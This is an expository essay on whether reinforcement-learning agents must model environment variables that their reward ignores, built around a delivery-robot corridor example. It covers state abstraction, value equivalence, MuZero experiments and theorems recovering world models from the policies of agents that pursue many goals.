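# Whether an agent's world model must represent the variables its reward ignores

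## What a world model is, and what it means for a reward to ignore a variable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. A world model is something inside the agent that predicts the results of its actions. Some learning methods deliberately build a world model and plan with it. Others only adjust the agent's behaviour by trial and error, with no part designed to make predictions. Researchers disagree about whether agents trained by trial and error end up modelling their surroundings anyway, especially the parts that the reward doesn't depend on.

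The disagreement over whether intelligence needs a world model is older than the current methods. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality to anticipate events. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues answer Brooks in *General agents contain world models* (2025) with a theorem about agents that can reach many different goals.

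Loose terminology makes the dispute harder to follow. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that people use "world model" for dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that even a rule for choosing actions can be regarded as an implicit model. Richens and colleagues use a stricter sense from reinforcement learning, in which a *world model* approximates the rules by which actions change the environment. A record of the environment's current state that doesn't cover what happens next is only a *state representation*.

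### A delivery robot

Our example is a robot that carries parcels along a corridor with five positions, numbered 1 to 5. The customer waits at position 5. A door stands between positions 3 and 4, and a button at position 3 opens it nine times out of ten. A lamp wired to the door is on whenever the door is open. A fountain beside the corridor cycles through eight phases, one per time step. A fixed camera shows the robot all of this. A delivery can start at any position from 1 to 4 and in any phase of the fountain, and the door is equally likely to start open or shut.

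The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment, which here covers the position, door, lamp and fountain. These have 5 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 160 combinations, but only 80 occur, because the lamp and door always match. An *action* is one of the agent's options at each step, and the robot can move left, move right or press the button. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. At position 3 with the door shut, for example, pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.9, while moving right leaves the robot where it is. The fountain advances by one phase whatever the robot does.

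The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. The robot gets 1 for the move from position 4 to position 5, which ends the delivery, and 0 for everything else. Agents do not simply chase the next reward. They aim at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and an open door, a robot at position 1 delivers on its fourth move and earns a return of 0.9³ = 0.729.

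A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed and, in some agents, from a stated goal. The robot's best policy is to move right everywhere except at position 3 with the door shut, where it presses the button. The *value* of a state is the average return a policy earns from there. *Regret* measures how far an agent falls short of a reference policy, usually the best one possible in the same environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes it as the difference between the two policies' expected rewards.

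At the start, the robot has neither the transition function nor the best policy. *Model-based* learning, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then runs a planning algorithm on the estimate. *Model-free* learning learns values or a policy directly, without estimating the model. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores one number for each state-action pair, the expected return after taking that action in that state. For the robot, this comes to 80 × 3 = 240 numbers, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has 80 × 3 × 80 = 19,200 entries. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* classifies an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less storage than the full model would.

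"Model-free" therefore describes an algorithm, not what a large neural network contains after being trained with it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) cite reports of map-like structures inside navigation agents that had learned without any explicit model.

### Three kinds of ignored variable

The robot's reward formula includes only the robot's position. It ignores the door, the lamp and the fountain, but these relate to the delivery in quite different ways.

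| Variable | Values | Part in the delivery | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | open, shut | decides whether the robot can get from 3 to 4 | upstream |
| Lamp | on, off | none of its own, but agrees with the door throughout training | correlated |
| Fountain | 8 phases | none | irrelevant |

An *upstream variable* is one that the reward formula does not mention but that causally affects something it does mention. The door affects the robot's position, so the robot earns less reward if it ignores the door. Starting from position 1, a policy that always moves right earns 0.729 if the door is open and nothing if it is shut, an average of 0.365. The best policy earns 0.729 if the door is open and 0.649 if it is shut, because pressing the button takes time and sometimes fails. Its average is 0.689, so the regret of always moving right is 0.324. Training on the delivery reward therefore pushes the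 robot towards some sensitivity to the door, though perhaps less than one would expect, because the best policy depends on the door only at position 3.

A *correlated variable* has no effect of its own on the reward, but in training it varies together with a variable that does. The reward therefore can't determine which of the two the robot learns to use. A policy that reads the lamp and a policy that reads the door choose the same action in each of the 80 states that occur and earn the same return, so further training on those states will not favour either. If the bulb burns out, the robot that reads the lamp will stay at position 3 and keep pressing the button indefinitely, even though the door is open.

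An *irrelevant variable* neither affects the reward nor carries information about anything that does. The fountain's phase is an example. The best policy takes the same action in all eight phases, and the value of a state is the same in all eight, so a robot that discards the phase loses no reward.

A robot that ignores the fountain's phase loses nothing on this reward, but it could on another. Suppose that the owner later rewards the robot for being at position 2 when the fountain reaches phase 8, to catch a cup of water. Now the phase determines when the robot should arrive, and the door no longer matters if the robot starts on the near side of it. The environment is the same in both tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that a representation that only has to determine whether a drawer opens can omit the drawer's texture but must keep its latch, and that new visual questions about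 the drawer may require much more detail.

Vakalis (2026) formalizes this relativity in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*. Her *task closure* is the smallest set of predictive coordinates sufficient to answer a given family of questions, up to a given time horizon, over the situations that actually arise. The closure depends on the horizon as well as the questions. For example, a model can leave out the door if it only has to predict where the robot will be after two moves to the right from position 1, but it needs the door to predict three moves.

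### Three senses of "represents"

"The robot represents the door" can mean several things, and experimenters test them in different ways.

A fact about the environment is *recoverable from the policy* when someone can work it out from the agent's choices alone. An observer who sees the robot press the button at position 3 can tell that the door is shut. But the observer can't recover the button's reliability, which is 0.9 in the transition function, because there is no other way through when the door is shut, so the best policy presses the button whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten. To learn that number, the observer would have to offer the robot an alternative goal with a known chance of success and see which goal it picks. Richens and colleagues extract transition probabilities from agents with many goals in roughly this way.

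A variable is *decodable* when a second, simple model, called a probe, can read its value from the network's activations, the numbers its units take on while it runs. Li and colleagues base their definition of a world model on this idea. They require a simple function, such as a linear one, that turns the activations of some layer into a simplified image of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, this image is the machine's place on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the image itself instead of reading it from the activations. In the stricter vocabulary, their definition describes a state representation, since it leaves out the effects of actions.

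To exclude trivial cases, they do not count something as learned by the network if an equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. The delivery robot's lamp is such a case. It appears as a bright patch at a fixed spot in the camera image, so a linear probe could detect it from the raw image.

A representation is *used* when changing it changes the network's behaviour as if the world had changed. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the writer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. To run the same experiment on the delivery robot, we would wait until it stood before a shut door, then overwrite the activations that represent "shut" with those that represent "open".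 If the robot then drove into the door, that would show it was using its representation of whether the door was open.

A network can easily represent a variable in one of these senses but not another. Suppose one layer of the robot's network has two blocks of units. One block encodes the position and the door, and the part of the network that picks the action reads only that block. The other encodes the phase of the fountain, because the camera picture contains the fountain and nothing in training removed that information. A probe can then decode the phase perfectly, but overwriting it doesn't change what the robot does. Since the robot acts the same way in all eight phases, nobody could recover the phase from its policy either. Li and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms and expect it in practice, because linear probes on large layers are powerful enough to find aspects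 of the world that the output doesn't use.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A failed probe also does not prove that a variable is absent. Vakalis counts a variable as present only above a fixed score, but she does not treat a lower score as zero information.

### Structural fidelity and distribution shift

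An agent can hold all the right variables and still have a poor model. *Structural fidelity* is the degree to which a learned model keeps apart the states that really differ, merges those that do not, and links them by the right transitions. One standard for which states "really differ" is *bisimulation*. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a, they give the same reward and the same probability of landing in each group C of bisimilar states:

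R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), with both sums over the states s′ in C.

In the delivery example, this merges the eight phases of the fountain and drops the lamp. That leaves ten combinations of position and door. The two at position 5 also merge, because nothing more can happen once the delivery is over, so nine states replace the original 80. A related notion, the *homomorphism*, also allows actions to be renamed, so a maze and its mirror image count as the same problem with left and right swapped.

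One can also group states by their best action, which gives just two groups for the robot, "press" and "move right". A network that grouped states this way would deliver every parcel, but its structural fidelity would be poor because it would put positions 1 and 4 in the same group. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical up to the output layers, on a maze with six two-way choices. One learned by DQN, which estimates the values of actions, and the other by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The DQN network had similar activations for states that were equivalent under a homomorphism, while the PPO network had similar activations for states that shared a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also equivalent under the homomorphism, so the overlap between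 the two groupings is too small to explain the PPO result. Both networks solved the maze, so good behaviour is weak evidence of structural fidelity.

As Vakalis notes, a model's state can include a variable that the model then updates incorrectly. A robot might correctly register that the fountain is in phase 4 but wrongly predict that phase 6 comes next. Fidelity also depends on what the model is meant to represent. The nine-state model is perfect for the delivery, but it is incomplete as a model of the whole environment because it omits the fountain.

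A *distribution shift* is a change between training and use in how the environment's variables are distributed or in how they affect one another. If the door used to be shut on half of deliveries and is now shut on nine out of ten, the best policy stays the same and only the average return falls. The burnt-out bulb changes how variables affect one another, and makes a policy that was faultless in training fail. Zhu mentions a familiar example from robotics, the gap between a simulator and the physical world. A change of task, such as the cup of water, is different because it alters the reward and leaves the environment as it was.

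### The question

If an agent does well on its reward, which parts of the transition function, beyond those that affect the reward, must be recoverable from its policy, decodable from its activations, or used in its choices? Does the answer change if the agent must also pursue other goals or cope with a distribution shift?

On one view, an agent needs to model only the variables that affect its reward. Richens and colleagues hold that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, the whole transition function can be recovered from its policy to within some error, including the parts that involve variables its reward ignores. Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that an agent that adapts to enough distribution shifts must have learned what causes what. Sceptics reply that information an outsider can extract from a policy is not necessarily a model that the agent has.

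## The case that a learner needs only what bears on its reward

The main argument for modelling only what bears on the reward is efficiency. A robot that ignores the fountain delivers just as many parcels and saves the memory and training time needed to track it. An abstraction that keeps only the position and the door cuts the robot's 160 combinations of variables to 10. The saving grows quickly with the number of irrelevant variables. With ten fountains, each starting in its own phase, there would be 10 × 8¹⁰ combinations of position, door and phases, or about 10.7 billion. A robot that learned a separate value for each would never visit most of them. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the human example that people can decide how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen without thinking about where their car is.

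In its strongest form, the view counts a variable as bearing on the reward if it appears in the reward formula or, like the door, affects one that does. On this view, training on one reward creates no pressure to represent other variables, and a learner with limited capacity does better without them. Even Richens and colleagues, who argue that agents with many goals need a world model, prove that their conclusion fails for agents that care only about immediate outcomes.

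### Merging states without losing reward

*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm for finding the coarsest bisimulation, a grouping in which states in the same group have equal rewards and equal chances of leading to each group. The robot's case is small enough to work through by hand.

The states start in two groups, one for position 4, where moving right earns a reward of 1, and one for everything else. Each round then splits any group whose members differ in which groups their actions lead to. Position 3 with the door open leaves the large group in the first round, because moving right from there leads to position 4. The two states at position 4 also separate, because moving left takes the robot to position 3 if the door is open and leaves it in place if the door is shut. Position 2 with the door open and position 3 with the door shut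 leave the large group next, and the splitting continues until there are nine groups. No round separates states that differ only in the fountain's phase, because each action has the same effect on position and door in all eight phases.

The result keeps more than the delivery requires. The best policy never moves left from position 4, so the door does not matter there.

Bisimulation is also too strict in that, unlike a homomorphism, it can't merge states that are mirror images of each other. Halvagal and colleagues give the example of a two-by-two grid with a reward in one corner. Bisimulation keeps all four squares separate, while a homomorphism merges the two beside the goal.

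Bisimulation also separates states that are only nearly alike. Suppose spray from the fountain wets the floor in phase 4, so the robot's wheels slip on one move in a thousand. The phase now affects the transition probabilities, so an exact grouping has to keep it, even though the best action is still the same in every phase. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied groupings that tolerate small differences like this and still allow near-optimal behaviour. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends guarantees of near-optimal performance to groupings in which the next group depends on more than the current group and the action. An agent can therefore do well with a compressed description that has no proper transition function.

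### Coarser groupings, and where they fail

An agent that only needs to collect this reward can merge more states. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five ways of grouping states, from bisimulation down to one that preserves only the best action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates their results. These appear below, with the number of groups each method yields for the robot during a delivery.

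| What the grouping preserves | Groups for the robot | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | 8 | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | 8 | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
| The value of every action, assuming the best policy afterwards | 8 | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
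| The best action and its value | 7 | finds the best policy | may never settle, but its top-valued actions are still optimal |
| The best action alone | 2 | can fail | can fail |

The robot's corridor is too simple to distinguish the top three rows. The grouping with seven members merges the two states at position 4. Moving right is best in both and gives a reward of 1. Moving left has a value of 0.81 if the door is open and 0.90 if it is shut, because a shut door keeps the robot next to the customer. After the merger, Q-learning stores a single value for moving left, which drifts between 0.81 and 0.90 as the robot's behaviour changes how often it meets an open door there. The drift doesn't harm deliveries, since both values are below 1. But if the owner started rewarding the robot for bringing parcels back from position 4, it would need to know whether the door was open, and the merged state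 doesn't include that.

Grouping by the best action alone fails even when the task stays the same. The "press" group contains only position 3 with the door shut, and the "move right" group contains everything else. Write V(press) and V(right) for the values that a planner assigns to the two groups. At position 3 with the door shut, it compares

- moving left, which leads to position 2 and so certainly to the "move right" group: γ V(right);
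- pressing the button, which works nine times in ten: γ [0.9 V(right) + 0.1 V(press)].

V(press) is lower than V(right) because the robot can earn nothing from the "press" group without first moving to the "right" group. Moving left therefore gets the higher value, so the robot moves back and forth between positions 2 and 3 and never opens the door. Its average return from position 1 drops from 0.689 to 0.365, the same as it would earn by always moving right.

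A table with only these two groups can store the best policy without error. But the groups cause problems when the robot tries to compute or improve a policy, because they hide that position 2 with the door shut is worse than position 3 with the door open. The risk also exists in practice, since the PPO network that Halvagal and colleagues trained had organized its activations largely by best action.

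Walsh and colleagues use a small grid world to show which variables are dropped as states are grouped more coarsely. The state contains the two coordinates of the agent's location, a colour and a counter. Advancing the counter always carries a penalty of 1, and advancing the colour carries a penalty of 1 plus the colour's current value. The best policy needs neither action. A grouping that preserves the value of every action under the best policy drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for an action the agent never needs. A grouping that preserves only the best action and its value drops both and keeps the two coordinates. It is the coarsest grouping in the family that still guarantees optimal planning. A grouping that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

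How much an agent can discard therefore depends on whether it is still learning. Once it has finished, it needs to know only the best action in each state, but until then it must also distinguish states by their value. It doesn't need to represent the counter or the fountain in either case.

### Models that only have to predict value

State abstraction asks which states a learner may confuse. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask the corresponding question about models: how wrong can a model be and still be just as good for planning? They start from the Bellman update, the basic step by which planning algorithms calculate values. Take any guess v at the value of each state. The update for a policy π replaces it with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

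T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

where the policy chooses the action A and the model supplies the reward and the next state S′. Let T̃_π be the same update computed with a different model. The two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱.

Such a model can be badly wrong about what happens. Suppose v gives the true value of each state under the robot's best policy. If the robot presses the button at position 3 with the door shut, the door opens with probability 0.9, which leaves the robot in a state worth 0.9. Otherwise the robot stays in a state worth 0.801, so the expected value of the next state is 0.890. In a false model, the button could instead move the robot through the shut door to position 4 with probability 0.687 and back to position 1 otherwise. Those states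 are worth 1 and 0.649, so the expected value is again 0.890. Planning with this v gives the same result in both models.

A second function reveals the error. Under the policy of always moving right, the robot earns nothing from position 1 or 3 while the door is shut. The true model then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the state after the button press, and the false model gives 0.687. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that only the true model remains when all policies and all functions are included.

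They also bound how quickly the set shrinks. With |S| states and |A| actions, the transition function has |S||A|(|S| − 1) free numbers. If a model is right for j independent policies and k independent functions, the set of equivalent models has dimension at most

|S| (|S||A| − jk).

The transition function has 270 free numbers for the robot's ten combinations of position and door and its three actions. With three policies, five functions reduce the bound to 150 and ten reduce it to zero. Three policies are enough to cover all others if together they try every action in every state.

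Learning from the delivery reward won't force the robot towards the true model, however many policies it evaluates. If neither the reward nor the policy depends on the fountain's phase, then the value of a state doesn't depend on it either, and adding and scaling such value functions only produces more functions that ignore the phase. Determining the whole transition function of the full 80-state environment would take 80 independent functions, but policies that ignore the phase can provide at most ten. The model has to become accurate about position and door, but its predictions of the phase can be arbitrary.

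Grimm and colleagues also show that trying to model everything can do harm. When a learner's model is too simple to capture the whole environment, the standard method chooses the version that makes the observed transitions most likely. They prove that this version may not be value equivalent, even when another model in the same class is. A small model trained to predict the whole camera image could use its capacity on the water and predict the door incorrectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-aware learning as deliberate misspecification, in which the model stays correct about value even if it is wrong about observations.

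### MuZero

The best-known system trained in this way is MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and did very well at Atari video games, without being given the rules. The first of its three networks encodes the current observation as a list of numbers, the *latent state*. The second, the dynamics network, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third predicts a value and a policy from any latent state. Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to explore possible sequences of actions through Monte Carlo tree search.

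During training, MuZero runs its dynamics network for several steps along a recorded game and adds up three errors at each step:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error.

The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. The target for the value is the outcome of the game or, in Atari, the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate from the search. The target for the policy is the share of the search that went to each action. No term compares the latent state with the board or the screen, so an error about the fountain would not increase the loss. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explicitly connects this training to the theory. It considers a weaker requirement, that a model only has to give the right eventual value for each policy. Under a modest smoothness assumption, it proves that minimizing a variant of MuZero's loss also minimizes the error on that requirement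 for the policy that collected the data.

In practice MuZero falls well short of this ideal. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total the real environment would give. For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over one or two steps, but the error grew steadily with the length of the sequence, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training. By this measure the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had generated their data.

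The models were less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues ranked every possible action sequence of length 8 by how likely the agent was to choose it, and they did the same for sequences of length 4 in the other two environments. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error, in all three environments and throughout training. The researchers also saved each agent at many points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents would later adopt. Such a model is a poor guide to improvement, because it can't be used to identify a good policy that the agent hasn't yet tried. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where policies can differ little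 in reward over the short horizon.

To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues removed the parts of MuZero that compensate for a weak model. They stopped the policy network from steering the search towards actions the agent already favours, so that the search treated all actions equally, and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network steered the search again, planning improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that this steering helps by keeping the search among action sequences for which the model is more accurate.

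These results give some support to the view that earning reward requires little modelling, since MuZero performs well with a model that can't evaluate most alternatives to what it already does. They are weaker evidence about the variables that a reward ignores, because He et al. measured errors in predicted reward, and a model could make all of these errors whether it tracked every irrelevant object on the screen or none of them.

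In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder to redraw the board or screen from the latent state. In the board games, the redrawn stones were mostly correct for familiar positions, and the predicted games stayed close to the real ones even over long sequences. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close for about five steps, the length used in training, and then deteriorated.

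The decoder could not show the ball in Breakout, even when it worked directly from the current screen. This is probably because the ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. It does not mean that MuZero had discarded the ball, since nobody can play Breakout well without responding to it.

In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied how much weight the training gave to redrawing the screen. The pictures were mostly wrong at low weights and much better at high ones, but the average score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had earlier found that adding a penalty for failing to reconstruct observations made MuZero's model more faithful and left its performance roughly unchanged. The reward therefore did not make these models retain a picture of the screen. However, the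 decoder's error also trained the rest of the network, so the pictures show what latent states can hold with that extra training, and may overstate what MuZero keeps without it.

In Gomoku, MuZero can predict correct values for impossible states. Its search sometimes continues past the end of a game, for example to a position where White completes a row of five after Black has already won. The rules don't allow such positions, and their redrawn boards are blurred. Yet the predicted values favoured the actual winner and stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end. Guei and colleagues also found that averaging many predictions cancels some of their errors in Go and Gomoku, which helps to explain how MuZero can plan with an inaccurate model. This protection is limited, though, and performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations per move.

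### How much one policy reveals

MuZero shows how little a model can contain and still succeed, but it cannot establish how much information a successful policy must carry about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate this amount exactly for a simple class of agents in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

They consider an environment with n states and m actions. For each state and action there are n probabilities for the next state, which must add up to 1, so the transition function has nm(n − 1) free numbers. An observer knows none of them and regards every possible transition function as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. There are mⁿ such policies. The observer then learns which of them is optimal for a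 given reward, which may depend only on the state and must not be the same in every state. On average, this reduces the observer's uncertainty about the environment by exactly

I(environment; policy) = n log₂ m bits.

The proof divides the space of environments into regions according to which policy is optimal. If policy A is best in one environment, we can construct another in which any other policy B is best by swapping the consequences of their actions in every state where they choose differently. B's actions now have the consequences that A's had before, so B is best in the new environment. The swap only rearranges the transition probabilities, so it doesn't change the volume of a region, and the regions for A and B must be equally large.

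The count could still be wrong if two policies were both optimal in a large share of environments. Harwood and colleagues rule this out by showing that the difference in value between two policies is a smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere. The points where such a function equals zero have no volume, so the space divides into mⁿ equal regions, and learning which one contains the true environment gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits. The result holds for discounted rewards, for long-run average rewards and, with a minor condition, for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

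With n = 10 and m = 4, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and an optimal policy for one reward provides 20 bits of information about the environment. That leaves almost everything about the environment open, because the transition function has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free numbers, each of which would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly. But 20 bits is also what it takes to write out the whole policy, at two bits per state to name one of four actions. Under this prior, everything in the policy is therefore informative about the environment, which is more than a reader of Brooks might have expected.

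The theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal one would reveal. They also make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

A more serious limitation here is that the uniform prior almost never produces an irrelevant variable. For the fountain to be irrelevant, the outcome probabilities of every action at every position, including the button's chance of opening the door, must be exactly the same in all eight phases. If those probabilities were drawn independently from a continuous range, the chance of that would be zero. Each phase would have its own best actions, and an optimal policy for the robot's 80 states and three actions would convey 80 log₂ 3, or about 127 bits. In the actual corridor, an optimal policy can use the same actions in every phase. An observer who knew beforehand that the phase didn't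 matter would only have to learn the actions for ten combinations of position and door, which is at most 10 log₂ 3, or about 16 bits.

Harwood and colleagues extend their result to any prior that is unchanged by relabeling the actions, but the extension doesn't show that an agent must represent irrelevant variables. Such a prior must give the robot's corridor the same weight as one in which "left" and "right" trade places only during phase 4, where a robot that ignored the fountain would drive the wrong way. The formula counts the bits that a policy conveys about the environment as a whole. It doesn't identify which variables those bits concern, and in the robot's case they could all be about the position and the door.

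## The case that an agent with many goals must model its whole environment

The delivery robot can ignore the fountain because it has only one reward, which the fountain doesn't affect. Suppose instead that the owner could give the robot any of a huge number of goals, some involving the fountain, and that it did reasonably well at all of them. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines the whole transition function to within some error. The error shrinks as the agent fails less often or copes with longer goals.

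Planning derives a policy from a transition function and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a transition function. The theorem covers the remaining case, in which an observer derives the transition function from the policy and the goals.

The good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well is a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a "model". Their own theorem assumes that the agent is competent at many goals, which rules out such a policy.

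### Environment, goals and competence

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and that the agent sees the full state. The environment must also be *communicating*, meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The corridor fails this condition because a delivery ends at position 5 and an open door never shuts. It would meet the condition if the robot could drive back from position 5, there were a second button at position 4, and a press could shut an open door. The robot could then reach each of the 80 states from any other.

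The agent in this setting has goals instead of a reward. The simplest goal is to bring about one of a set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is an ordered list of these sub-goals, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. For example, "Be at position 2 in phase 8, then at position 5" has depth 2. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or", and the agent then needs to complete only one of them.

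The competence assumption has two parameters, the depth n and a failure rate δ between 0 and 1. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 40% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 has to achieve it at least 20% of the time.

Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an observer works out from the policy. The theorem states that

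|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is optimal and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error is still at most 0.07 if the agent achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent with long-term goals must learn a world model.

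The error is zero for transitions that are certain or impossible. In the fountain, for example, phase 5 always follows phase 4. The bound is loosest for rare transitions, relative to their probability. Suppose again that spray makes the robot's wheels slip on one move in a thousand. At depth 101 the error can be as large as 0.0045 even for an optimal agent, more than four times the probability of a slip. The bound does not fall to 0.001, the probability of a slip, until depth 1,999. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may never have to learn some rare transitions.

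### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

Suppose the button is worn and works seven times in ten. An observer wants to recover this number from the policy, for a robot that stands at position 3 in phase 4 with the door shut. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- first move left, then press the button in exactly that situation ten times, with the door opening at most k times;
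- first move right, then do the same, with the door opening more than k times.

The first move commits the robot to one alternative. Between presses it has to shut the door if it opened, return to position 3 and wait for phase 4, but there is no deadline. In a communicating environment, a patient agent can always get back to the required state. The button is therefore the only source of uncertainty, and the chance of exactly r openings in N presses is the binomial probability

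N! / (r!(N − r)!) × Pʳ(1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

With N = 10 and P = 0.7, the two alternatives compare as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The observer asks about each k in turn. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so she estimates P as 7/10. Her estimate matches P exactly partly by luck, because any probability from roughly 0.65 to 0.74 would produce the same switch.

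A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose either alternative when neither is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other, which is the case at k = 6 and k = 7. It must still move right at k = 5 and left at k = 8. It therefore first switches to the left at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one standard deviation of the mean, NP. The standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), so dividing by N gives an error of at most √(P(1 − P)/N). Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for its outcome, and the first move adds another. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound for δ = 0. A positive failure rate δ multiplies this bound by 1/√(1 − δ).

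To recover the whole transition function, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The corridor has 19,200 of these, so with 50 attempts and 50 values of k for each combination, the observer would need 960,000 goals. A search that halves the range of k each time would need about 115,000. These are still a tiny fraction of the goals the theorem covers, since it assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth.

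This method doesn't work for goals of depth 1, for which the bound is infinite. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that no other method would work if the agent only has to achieve its goal at the very next step. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal for every immediate goal, so any policy is consistent with any value of any one transition probability. At most, the choices of an agent with only immediate goals reveal comparisons between actions, such as that pressing the button is more likely to open the door than moving.

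### An experiment with known transition probabilities

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used this estimate to plan for each goal. The extraction procedure had access only to the agent's choices. Its goals were simpler than those in the proof and required the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the error in the extracted probabilities, averaged over ten agents in each case.

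| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduce the error at first, but it then levels off at a value that depends on the agent's experience, probably because the extraction has by then recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each of the 100 pairs of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table.

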